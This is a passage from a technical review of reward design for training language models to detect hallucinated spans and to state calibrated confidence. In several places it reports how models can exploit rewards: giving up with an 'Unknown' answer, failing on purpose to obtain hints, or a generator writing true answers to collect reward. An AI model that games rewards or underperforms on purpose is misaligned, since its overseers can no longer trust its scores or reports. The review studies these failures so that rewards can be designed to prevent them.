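GRPO's gain over SFT came almost entirely from precision. CAPO's precision was two points lower than GRPO's, but its recall was four points higher. Most of CAPO's advantage over GRPO came from the data-to-text task, where span-F1 rose from 56.3 to 60.4. CAPO scored 0.3 points lower than GRPO on summaries and 1.4 points higher on question answering, a small lead given CAPO's standard deviation of 4.4 points on that task. The supervised models listed spans without reasoning first, so the training objective is not the only difference that could affect their scores relative to the other models.

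*SOPO* objects that CAPO scales advantages after standardising them, which can move a group's mean advantage away from zero. It reports that training became unstable when it scaled its own advantages this way. But the problem arises when rollouts in the same group get different factors. As Su and colleagues describe CAPO, the factor appears to depend on whether the text itself is clean, so the whole group would share it and the mean would stay at zero.

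Su and colleagues also tested Dr.GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Without that division, the size of the reward matters again, so they varied the reward for correctly flagging no spans.

| Reward for correct silence | Average span-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 53.6 | 52.3 |
| 0.5 | 54.7 | 62.2 | 49.4 |
| 1.0 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 45.8 |

In the table, recall falls as the reward for silence rises, but the paper's text states that a higher reward increases recall and lowers precision. The table is more plausible because it matches the expected rewards for uncertain texts. If correct silence earns *γ*, marking has the higher expected reward when *p* exceeds *γ*/(*γ* + *F*). With *F* = 0.5, that threshold rises from 0.17 at *γ* = 0.1 to 0.5 at *γ* = 0.5 and 0.67 at *γ* = 1.

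Su and colleagues conclude that rescaling the reward can't fix the drift and that standardising is crucial, but their results support a weaker claim. They tried only three settings, and the middle one scored 0.5 points above standard GRPO and 1.2 below CAPO.

### What the trained detector picks up

To test whether the skill transfers to new kinds of text, Su and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on two of RAGTruth's three tasks and tested it on the third. On each held-out task, it outperformed the Qwen reasoning models, including some larger ones, and GPT-4o mini. They describe it as competitive with GPT-5 and close to the version trained on all three tasks. They take this as evidence that a detector needs reasoning trained specifically for detection. The results also show that the skill isn't tied to one kind of text, although the same six models wrote the answers for all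 three tasks and the labels follow the same guidelines.

The written reasoning is less convincing than the scores. In one example, an article says a Santa Barbara restaurant offers catering, which the restaurant's data record doesn't list. The untrained model accepted the claim. The trained model correctly marked "catering services", and Su and colleagues describe its reasoning as genuine and grounded. But that reasoning only calls the claim inconsistent with the data and speculates about a typing error, without mentioning that the record has no entry for catering. In another example, the model makes what they call a common mistake when converting between 24-hour and 12-hour times.

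Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) start from this weakness in *RLSeek*. They analysed the errors of detectors trained this way and found a strong association between wrong predictions and reasoning that doesn't quote the source. Their method requires the model to quote the relevant passage at every checking step. They report consistent gains on RAGTruth and on a set of news summaries, with only a little more reasoning. In the restaurant example, the model would have to quote the list of services before judging the claim about catering.

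### Hints from a teacher model

On hard texts, all eight rollouts in a group may miss the error and earn zero, so under GRPO the model learns nothing from the texts where it most needs to improve. *SOPO* deals with this by letting a larger model give hints during training.

The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, writes its reasoning and lists its spans. If its span-F1 is at least 0.6, the rollout ends. Otherwise, with a probability of 0.6, an 80-billion-parameter teacher replies with a hint. The teacher has the correct spans but must not reveal them. It names the first step where the reasoning went wrong, briefly explains the problem and asks a leading question. The student then tries again, for up to six turns in all. The span-F1 cutoff keeps the student from fitting every quirk of the human labels.

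Two rules keep the student from relying on hints. The reward for a rollout is the average span-F1 over all its turns, so failing on purpose to get a hint lowers the reward. Before computing the advantage, the method also multiplies that average by 1 − 0.2 × (*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of turns. If a student scores 0.2 on its first attempt and 0.8 after a hint, its average is 0.5, which the scaling reduces to 0.4, while a student that scores 0.5 in a single turn keeps 0.5. After training, the model works in a single turn without hints.

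| Training of the 4B model | Span-F1 on RAGTruth | Precision | Recall | F1 for whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.7 | 57.5 | 59.9 | 84.7 |
| GRPO | 60.2 | 66.4 | 55.1 | 84.0 |
| CAPO | 60.4 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 83.9 |
| SOPO | 63.3 | 67.3 | 59.8 | 84.8 |

Here too, the model tended to flag less after training. GRPO raised precision by 9 points over the supervised model but lowered recall by 5, and CAPO recovered most of that recall. SOPO kept the precision gain without losing recall. The case-level score in the last column hardly changed, so reinforcement learning improved where the model placed its flags much more than its ability to tell answers with errors from those without.

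The models in this table were not all trained on the same amount of data. The paper split RAGTruth's training set into 5,090 examples for supervised fine-tuning and 10,000 for reinforcement learning. It describes no separate training run for the SFT baseline, and its appendix lists only one supervised stage before reinforcement learning, which produced the starting model. The baseline is therefore almost certainly that starting model, trained on 5,090 examples, while the other three models were trained on 10,000 more.

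SOPO's lead over GRPO and CAPO is better supported. Over ten selected evaluation runs per model, SOPO averaged 63.3, CAPO 59.8 and GRPO 59.5. Hints increased training compute by about 19%, but a SOPO model stopped at GRPO's compute budget still averaged 63.0. All of these runs used the same trained models, so they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. The benefit was 1.9 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter student model but only 0.4 for an older 8-billion-parameter one.

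Span-F1 varied with the type of hint. It was 62.3 with the leading question alone and 59.5 with the analysis alone, which was no better than GRPO. When the teacher could reveal facts from the correct answer, the student earned higher rewards early in training but reached only 61.7 on the test set, probably because it learned to depend on information it would not have later.

Hints helped most with short false phrases that involved a subtle logical error. For spans between the shortest 0.5% and 1%, the average F1 rose from 0.31 with GRPO to 0.56 with hints. The full hints added little for the very shortest spans, typically a wrong number or date such as "1921". *SOPO* attributes this to the task being string matching, with no chain of reasoning for the teacher to correct.

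### Longer reasoning and less variety

*SOPO* also reports that outputs grew steadily longer during ordinary GRPO training, which it attributes partly to an objective that favours long outputs when a model is struggling to be correct. On the test set, the GRPO model averaged 1,250 tokens per text and the SOPO model 751, which cut the average response time by 47%. The scaling by turns rewards the student for getting the spans right without a long exchange, though it doesn't penalise length directly.

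The other side effect is a loss of variety, which researchers measure as entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Under GRPO and CAPO, entropy fell close to zero by about step 600, meaning the model almost always picked the same token. At that point the rollouts in a group are nearly identical, so their rewards are too, and the advantages vanish. SOPO kept higher entropy throughout and needed about 200 steps to reach a training reward that took CAPO about 600.

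The paper also reports results for the same models on four other benchmarks, with ten evaluation runs for each. PsiloQA contains answers with the false spans marked, and the task in the mathematics set is to identify the wrong steps in worked solutions.

| Benchmark | Measure | GRPO | CAPO | SOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsiloQA | Span-F1 | 72.5 | 72.7 | 73.9 |
| Mathematics problems | Span-F1 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
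| LLM-AggreFact | Balanced accuracy | 72.6 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| HaluEval | Accuracy | 67.5 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

SOPO had the highest average on all four benchmarks, but its lead over CAPO was often small. On PsiloQA and LLM-AggreFact, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. The SOPO model with GRPO's computing budget matched CAPO on LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval. CAPO's lead over GRPO on those two benchmarks suggests that correcting the drift matters more on unfamiliar text than the overall RAGTruth scores imply.

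### Rewarding explanations

A span shows readers where an error is, but not why it is one. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector that gives a verdict on a single claim and explains its verdict. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning and explanations written by DeepSeek-V3.2, then trained it with GRPO. The model earns one point each for a correct verdict, the correct format, and an explanation that leads a copy of Llama 3.1 8B without this training to the correct verdict.

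Rewarding a model only for whether its verdict is correct doesn't discourage it from flagging errors. If a claim has probability *p* of being hallucinated, the average reward is *p* for calling it hallucinated and 1 − *p* for calling it supported, so flagging gives the higher reward whenever an error is more likely than not. The drift toward not flagging errors in RL4HS comes from asking the model to locate them as well.

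FaithLens averaged a macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for supported and hallucinated claims) of 86.4 across 12 datasets, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 56.3 for the original Llama. It scored 82.6 with only fine-tuning and 83.4 with only reinforcement learning, so both stages helped.

Removing the reward for explanations lowered the average only slightly, to 85.7, but GPT-4.1's rating of the explanations fell more, from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100. The reward could be exploited, because a weak model might follow an explanation that merely asserts the verdict, but human judges found little sign of this. They compared 120 FaithLens explanations with GPT-4o's and rated the FaithLens ones more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, though also slightly less readable.

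### Rewarding format, verdict and location together

Liu and colleagues used their 18,453 synthetic examples to train HDM-4B-RL, which gives a verdict, lists the false sentences, explains them and writes a corrected answer. They applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-4B because they feared that fine-tuning would damage its existing ability to reason. The reward is

*R* = 1.0 × *R*(structure) + 0.5 × *R*(accuracy) + 0.5 × *R*(location)

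The structure reward checks that software can read the report, and the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct verdict. The structure reward has as much weight as the other two rewards combined, but GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the structure reward cancels out once every rollout has the right format.

The location reward compares each listed passage with the labelled false sentences. If one contains the other, the passage earns the ratio of their lengths. Listing only "in 1921" for a false sentence of 45 characters would earn 7/45, or 0.16. The program adds up these scores and divides the total by the number of labelled sentences. A passage that matches nothing doesn't change the total, so listing every sentence in the answer would earn the full location reward. Span-F1 has the opposite problem, because a single false alarm in a clean text reduces the reward to zero. The accuracy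 reward discourages flagging clean answers, but it doesn't discourage marking too much in a faulty one.

Across seven datasets, training raised the average macro-F1 for verdicts from 76.7 to 79.7. The larger Qwen3-32B scored 81.7. The biggest gains were 8.8 points on HaluEval and 7.2 on RAGTruth, while the score fell slightly on two others.

The evidence on location is weaker. On 285 faulty summaries, HDM-4B-RL had a hit rate of 58.7%, scored similarly to the location reward. With the same kind of single prompt, GPT-4.1 reached 59.1% and Qwen3-32B 64.9%. Liu and colleagues give no figure for Qwen3-4B before training, so it's unclear how much the location reward helped. The test also contained no clean summaries, where excessive marking would have been easiest to see.

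### Training against a generator of false answers

All these detectors learn from a fixed collection of texts, which can become too easy as they improve. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a second model to keep writing harder ones. A generator and a detector start from the same base model. The generator reads a question and a document and writes a false answer, and the detector tries ten times to catch it. If the detector succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts, the generator's reward is

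*R* = 0 if *s* = 0, and 1 − *s* otherwise

The generator receives a reward of 0.8 for a false answer that the detector catches in two of ten attempts, and no reward for one that the detector always or never catches. The generator therefore learns to write errors that are hard but not impossible to find. Training then switches to the detector, which learns from the new false answers and an equal number of faithful ones, and the cycle repeats.

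The generator could also earn this reward by writing true answers, which the detector would rarely call false. Yang and colleagues block this by requiring that an answer either omits the known correct answer or contains a name found in neither the question nor the document. They also subtract a point for refusals and empty phrases. Without the first requirement, the generator's average reward rose to 1.0, and none of ten answers checked by hand contained a hallucination, compared with nine of ten when all the safeguards were in place.

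To test whether the generator has to keep learning, they compared a generator that keeps learning with a fixed one, giving the detector the same amount of training in both cases. The table gives the average macro-F1 on LLM-AggreFact.

| Stage | Generator that learns | Fixed generator |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Round 1 | 83.8 | 83.3 |
| Round 2 | 84.4 | 73.6 |

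The fixed generator was almost as useful in the first round, but continuing with it in the second seriously hurt performance. On RAGTruth, three rounds with a learning generator raised a 7-billion-parameter detector's average F1 for whole answers from 67.4 to 74.3, close to GPT-4o's 74.5. This detector had learned its reasoning from its own successful attempts. A model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned directly on RAGTruth's labels, without reasoning, scored higher, at 78.9, and one round of self-play raised that to 80.5.

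The detector lists spans, but its reward depends only on whether it judged the whole answer correctly. Yang and colleagues chose this reward because a small generator can't reliably mark the false words in its own text. Their scores are also for whole answers, so they don't show how well the detector locates errors. On RAGTruth, the detector in *HARPO* reached a span-F1 of 44.4 when it was rewarded only for its verdict on the whole answer, and 50.4 when training also used the labelled spans. Even with the labelled spans, it located errors less well than supervised fine-tuning in the question-answering task, scoring 53.6 against 61.3.

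## Rewards for honest confidence scores

A reward for marking incorrect spans requires text in which somebody has already marked the errors. When a model answers a question from memory, training software can often check only whether the answer matches a stored reference. That is enough to train another kind of flag, a confidence score that gives the model's chance of being right. Because the software can check only whether each answer was right, not how likely it was to be right, the reward must be highest on average when the model reports its actual chance. Statisticians call a reward with this property a proper scoring rule.

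### A reward that peaks at the true probability

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) at MIT. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer and states a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence:

*R* = *c* − (*p* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (*p* − 1)² = 2*p* − *p*², and a wrong one earns −*p*². If the answer's true probability of being right is *q*, the expected reward is

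*q*(2*p* − *p*²) − (1 − *q*)*p*² = 2*pq* − *p*²

The expected reward's slope with respect to *p* is 2*q* − 2*p*. The slope is positive when *p* is below *q* and negative when *p* is above it, so the expected reward peaks at *p* = *q*, where it equals *q*². The expected reward also equals *q*² − (*p* − *q*)², so misstating confidence lowers it by the squared difference between *p* and *q*.

Suppose a model dates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1921 and has a 20% chance of being right. Stating a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.04 on average, while stating 0.9 earns 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45. If the model instead answers "1911" with a 70% chance of being right, an honest score earns 0.49 on average. An honest score earns *q*² on average, where *q* is the chance that the answer is right, so the model still gains by giving its best answer.

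### Logarithmic and linear rewards

The logarithmic reward is also proper. It is log *p* for a right answer and log(1 − *p*) for a wrong one. The slope of its expected value is *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = *q*.

A linear reward of −|*p* − *c*| is not proper, although it looks as reasonable. Its expected value is −*q* + *p*(2*q* − 1), which is a straight line in *p*. The best report is therefore 1 when *q* is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below, so a model that is right 70% of the time would learn to report full confidence.

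| Reward for the confidence | Wrong at 0.5 | Wrong at 0.9 | Wrong at 0.99 | Best report if *q* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | −0.25 | −0.81 | −0.98 | 0.7 |
| Logarithmic | −0.69 | −2.30 | −4.61 | 0.7 |
| Linear | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.99 | 1 |

The logarithmic penalty for a confident error has no limit, so developers have to cap it. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that this makes the rule slightly improper. If probabilities below 0.001 are treated as 0.001, a model with a 99.95% chance of being right does better by stating 100%. The distortion affects only such extreme cases, and the squared error needs no cap.

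In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic reward to train Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 10. Its calibration error fell from 34.6% to 2.3%, and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. A probe trained on the model's internal activations had a similar calibration error of 1.9% but separated right from wrong answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.82.

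Bani-Harouni and colleagues generated each answer first and then trained the model only on its confidence, so accuracy stayed at 63%. If training also changes the answers, a reward for calibration alone can make them much less accurate.

### When giving up pays

Under the squared error alone, a model that honestly reports its chance *q* of being right receives an average reward of −*q*(1 − *q*). An answer with a 70% chance of being right averages −0.21, while an answer that is certainly wrong and has a confidence of 0 receives 0, the maximum. A model that learns its answers and scores together could therefore get the maximum reward by giving nonsense answers with a confidence of 0. RLCR's correctness term adds *q* to the average reward, which makes it *q*² and removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose.

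The correctness term must also be large enough relative to the confidence term. If the squared error counts double, the expected reward for honest confidence becomes *q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*) = 2*q*² − *q*, which is negative whenever *q* is below 0.5. With correctness plus the logarithmic reward, giving up has a higher expected reward than answering with honest confidence whenever *q* is below about 0.65.

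*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit these gaps. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about supplied texts, some of which lacked the passages needed to answer. The table shows the model's accuracy at three levels of difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
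| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and squared error (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic reward | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Squared error or logarithmic reward alone | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |

In relative terms, accuracy fell most on the hard questions, where giving up most often earns a higher reward than trying to answer. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Both the doubled squared error and the full logarithmic term drove accuracy to zero on one set of mathematics problems but did little damage on another, so a bad incentive doesn't always produce bad behaviour. A logarithmic term with about a fifth of the weight caused no visible harm on any dataset.

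### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it had not trained on, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on unseen datasets | Calibration error | AUROC |
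|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 53% | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 37% | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward and a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7% | 0.66 | 53.9% | 24% | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21% | 0.68 |

After training with the correctness reward, the model's confidence scores were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR made the scores informative but lowered accuracy by one point. It did slightly better than a second 7-billion-parameter model that Damani and colleagues trained to judge the answers.

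On mathematics, RLCR lowered the calibration error from 26% to 10% with almost no loss of accuracy. The separate classifier was equally well calibrated on these problems and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67). RLCR matched the classifier after brief supervised fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on unseen datasets then dropped from 50.9% to 43.8%.

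RLCR models write an analysis of their uncertainty before they state a confidence score. When Damani and colleagues told the trained model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9%. When they asked a model trained only for correctness to write one, its error fell from 37% to just 34%, so most of the benefit came from RLCR's reward.

A calibration error of 21% on unseen datasets is still large. The trained model's confidence scores on those datasets were also inconsistent, often adding up to more than 1 across incompatible answers it gave in repeated attempts at the same question.

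### Proper rewards that train different models

All proper scoring rules have the same optimum, but training stops well short of it. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same 120-billion-parameter model to predict news events with each of five proper rules, using the same data and number of training steps, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. The logarithmic reward gave the lowest calibration error, 4.3%, against 5.7% for the squared error and 11.0% before training. The squared error gave the highest AUROC, 0.751 against 0.741 for the logarithmic reward. A rule that is sensitive mainly to changes in probability near 0.5 left the calibration error at 9.5%. The differences between the two leading rules are small, and the main comparison trained the model only once with each rule.

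Turtel and colleagues also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because it changes the scale of the reward from group to group. The effect can be severe when every rollout in a group faces the same outcome, as in forecasting or when the answer is fixed. Suppose the true probability is 0.3, and two rollouts state 0.2 and 0.3. If the event happens, the 0.3 report earns 0.15 more than the other. If it doesn't, the 0.3 report earns 0.05 less. On average, the honest report earns 0.3 × 0.15 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.01 more. Standardising makes the squared error act something like the linear reward, because the two advantages are always +1 and −1. The honest report's advantage then averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so training favours 0.2.

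### From a threshold to a flag

To turn confidence scores into flags, someone chooses a threshold *t*, and software marks every claim that scores below it.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 |

With *t* = 0.5, the software flags 10 claims, of which 8 are wrong. Precision is 80%, but recall is 31%, because 18 of the 26 errors go unmarked. With *t* = 0.7, it flags 40 claims and catches 20 errors, so precision falls to 50% and recall rises to 77%. The right *t* depends on how much harm errors do. If checking a claim takes one minute and an unnoticed error wastes ten, checking saves time on average when 10 × (1 − *p*) is more than 1, so the software should flag every claim with *p* below 0.9.

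Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) based training on such thresholds in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, published at ICLR 2026. Their method lets the user set *t*. They first put *t* in the prompt and penalized wrong answers by *t*/(1 − *t*), as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. This failed because the model's refusal rate hardly changed with *t*, and the model refused too often even at *t* = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

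They then had the model state a confidence *p* without seeing any threshold, and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalty finite, they rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. Answering still pays exactly when *q* exceeds *t*, since it earns 2*q* − 1 on average. A model that states *p* answers at every threshold up to *p* and abstains at every threshold above it. The abstentions contribute the integral of 2*t* − 1 from *p* to 1, which is *p* − *p*². The average rewards are therefore

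right: *p* + (*p* − *p*²) = 2*p* − *p*²  wrong: −*p* + (*p* − *p*²) = −*p*²

This is the RLCR reward again. It prepares the model for every threshold equally, and the user can change *t* later without retraining.

Wu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. The model's confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 after training for correctness alone and 0.71 for GPT-5, which was only prompted to give its confidence. The model's accuracy was 39.5%, slightly higher than the 36.1% after training for correctness alone but far below GPT-5's 68%.

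The skill only partly carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70, and calibration error fell from 82% to 46%. Wu and colleagues point out that this matches Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the result is poor in absolute terms. The model answered only 6% of the questions correctly, so its average confidence may have been around one half.

Training models directly to abstain may work better when abstention is the only goal. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models rewarded for abstaining when they would otherwise fail gave more right answers at lower error rates than RLCR models with a threshold. The reward had to be designed carefully, because an ordinary reinforcement-learning update could lead the model to abstain on everything. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) also trains models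 to follow a confidence target in the prompt.

### Weighting outputs by the model's self-judgement

A score can also be honest in the sense that it reflects how consistent the model's own answers are. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), at Yale and Google, trained models to report such scores in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. If a model answers "1911" in six of ten attempts, its score for that answer should be about 0.6. They call this faithful calibration, as opposed to factual calibration, which is measured against the truth.

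In their method, RLMF, the model writes an answer with one score per sentence. Its reward combines faithful calibration with factual calibration, accuracy and format. The model also predicts what share of its scores will be close to its measured consistency. If *F* is the true share and *F*′ the prediction, the quality of this self-judgement is

*Z* = 1 − (*F*′ − *F*)²

When an output's scores are more faithful than the group's average, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + *Z*. Suppose four of five scores are faithful, so *F* is 0.8, and this part is 0.20. A prediction of 0.7 gives *Z* = 0.99 and raises it to about 0.40, while a prediction of 0.1 gives *Z* = 0.51 and raises it to only about 0.30. Outputs with below-average faithfulness get no adjustment, so a model can't make up for bad scores by predicting that they are bad.

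Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. Their measure of faithfulness runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RLMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

With special prompting, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. The paper's headline gain of 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning was for Qwen, which the ordinary method had made worse. The gain for Llama was 9%.

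A faithful score can't flag an error that the model makes in every attempt. The factual part of the reward is meant to counter this, but it didn't help both models. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLMF improved the Brier score against the truth for Qwen (from 0.26 to 0.19) and worsened it for Llama (from 0.20 to 0.26).

### A calibrated target instead of right and wrong

Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, combined consistency with correctness before training began. They sampled several answers to each question and computed an entropy score, which is high when the answers differ widely in meaning. On separate questions with known answers, they fitted a curve that converts this entropy into a probability of error. The model then learned, through GRPO, to state an uncertainty *u* close to the resulting target *u*\*:

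*R* = 1 − max(0.05, |*u* − *u*\*|)

This linear reward doesn't push reported confidence to 0 or 1 because the target is a fixed number, such as 0.3, and the reward is highest within 0.05 of it. A linear reward pushes reports to 0 or 1 only when the target itself switches between 0 and 1.

They compared it with a squared-error reward on Qwen2.5-7B. They trained both versions on trivia and search questions, with the answers fixed in advance, then tested them on GSM8K's school mathematics problems without further training.

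| Training | Calibration error, familiar questions | AUROC | Calibration error, GSM8K | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Squared error | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy-based target | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.15% | 0.67 |

The two trained models differed greatly in calibration on GSM8K, but they separated right from wrong answers equally well. With the squared error, the level of the scores did not transfer from trivia to mathematics, so a threshold of 0.5 chosen on trivia would flag the wrong share of mathematics answers. A developer with some labelled mathematics problems could correct the level afterwards, but the entropy-based target makes that correction less necessary.

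One model and one unseen dataset aren't enough to show that it does so in general. The squared-error version may also have been at a disadvantage. Jenane and colleagues describe GRPO as using normalised rewards, and if they divided by the standard deviation, their fixed answers would have created the drift towards 0 and 1 described above. The entropy-based version avoids this drift because its target doesn't vary within a question. Other proper rewards have also transferred unevenly. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the model's calibration error fell from 45% to 11% on medical questions but stayed near 29% on common-sense questions.

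### One score for many claims

When an answer makes many claims, it is unclear what a single confidence score should mean. It could be the probability that every claim is correct, which falls quickly as the answer gets longer. Twenty independent claims that are each 95% certain are all correct only 36% of the time, so software that flags answers scoring below 0.5 would flag the whole answer, even though on average only one claim is wrong. The score could instead be the expected share of correct claims, but that would be 0.95 here, and the error would go unnoticed. With either score, the reader can't tell which claim is likely to be wrong.

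When software can check each item, it is simple to give each one its own confidence score and reward. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this when they also trained on questions with several answers. Calibration error fell from 53% to 8%, but the AUROC was 0.69, well below the 0.86 for single-answer questions.

Often, as in mathematics, only the final result is labeled right or wrong. Wu and colleagues therefore had the model score its confidence in each step of its solution, combined the scores into one number, and applied the squared-error reward to that number. Multiplying the scores hid overconfidence in individual steps. If a wrong solution has ten steps with a confidence of 0.8 each, the product is 0.11, which is suitably low for the whole solution even though every step has a high score. If the lowest score is used instead, the model must give at least one step a score of 0.11 to reach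 the same combined score, and it does best to choose the step most likely to be wrong.

GPT-5 then judged every step on BeyondAIME. The AUROC for single steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with the product and 0.79 with the minimum. Calibration remained weak, with an error of 26% even with the minimum. Using the minimum also provides no training signal about a second wrong step, because only the lowest score affects the reward.

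## Marking doubt and retracting claims in mid-answer

A flag in the middle of an answer leaves time to look up the doubtful fact or retract a false claim before the model builds on it. Rewards for these flags are harder to design, because training software can often check only whether the final answer is right, not where the reasoning went wrong.

### A reward for markers in the reasoning

Guo and colleagues, at Berkeley and Virginia Tech, trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a fixed "uncertain" marker whenever its reasoning reaches a doubtful point. On a test question about where the founder of the National Women's Party was born, the trained model correctly named Alice Paul, wrote that it could not find her birthplace, and put the marker there.

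Training started with supervised fine-tuning on example responses and continued with GRPO on the same 11,000 trivia-style questions. A program checks whether the final answer is right and whether the marker appears anywhere in the response.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If an answer has probability *q* of being right, the expected reward is 5*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 7*q* − 2 without a marker and 3.5*q* with one. A marker therefore raises the expected reward when *q* is below 4/7, or about 57%. For the answer "1921", which has a 20% chance of being right, a marker raises the expected reward from −0.6 to 0.7. For an answer with a 90% chance, it lowers the expected reward from 4.3 to 3.15.

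Under this table, adding markers after the first would not lower the score. Guo and colleagues therefore deduct 0.5 points for each marker beyond the second, up to a maximum deduction of 2 points. A wrong answer with six markers scores −2, the same as a wrong answer with none.

The reward does not depend on where the marker appears. In the Curie example, a marker beside "Warsaw" would receive the same reward as one beside "1921". Guo and colleagues found first markers at all stages of the responses. This confirms that the model writes them while reasoning, but not that it puts them beside the errors. In one response, the model correctly states that England last won the World Cup in 1966, then writes the marker and adds that it is unclear when England last won, "since they haven't won it since 1966".

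The training also departs from standard GRPO, which compares several rollouts for the same question. The paper lists a group size of one, so that comparison wasn't possible. Rewards from easy and hard questions were apparently compared with each other instead, which would make the training signal noisier.

### How many errors carry a marker

Guo and colleagues report two sets of results that are easy to confuse. The first is for a pipeline that adds a probe, which reads the model's activations around the first marker and determines whether to retrieve evidence. On the development set, the pipeline sent 128 of the untrained model's 848 wrong answers (15.1%) to retrieval, compared with 576 of the trained model's 653 (88.2%).

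These figures measure the model and the probe together. The paper's counts imply that only about 499 of the trained model's wrong answers, or 76%, contained a marker. That is fewer than the 576 sent to retrieval, so either the probe also acted on unmarked answers or the counts come from different runs.

The second set of results covers the markers alone and is averaged over six question-answering datasets. The share of wrong answers with a marker rose from about 46% to 82%. The paper describes this rise as 38.0% to 58.7%, but those figures must be shares of all answers, because adding the corresponding figures for right answers gives the total marking rate.

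The trained model also marked about 36% of its right answers, up from 3%. Its accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain comes from learning the format, because the untrained model gave a readable final answer only 59% of the time.

An earlier version of the reward gave the same four outcomes 5 points (right, unmarked), 1 point (right, marked), 0 points (wrong, marked) and −1 point (wrong, unmarked). With those values, marking raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 20%. The table compares the two versions on 1,100 held-out questions.

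| Reward | Marking pays below | Accuracy | Wrong answers marked | Right answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 29.7% | 39.3% | 8% |
| 5, 1, 0, −1 | 20% | 48.7% | 61.2% | 16% |
| 5, 3.5, 0, −2 | 57% | 46.6% | 76.0% | 36% |

The model marked more of its errors with the final reward, but the earlier reward separated right from wrong answers slightly better, by 45 points against 40. The model therefore caught more errors mostly because it marked answers more readily. That may be the right choice when a marker only triggers a search that uses few resources, but it is less attractive when a person has to check every marked answer.

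### A score at the end for comparison

In the other arm of the study, the model gives a confidence score after its answer and earns the same squared-error reward as in RLCR. This reward is highest on average when the score is honest. With training, calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 89% to 4%.

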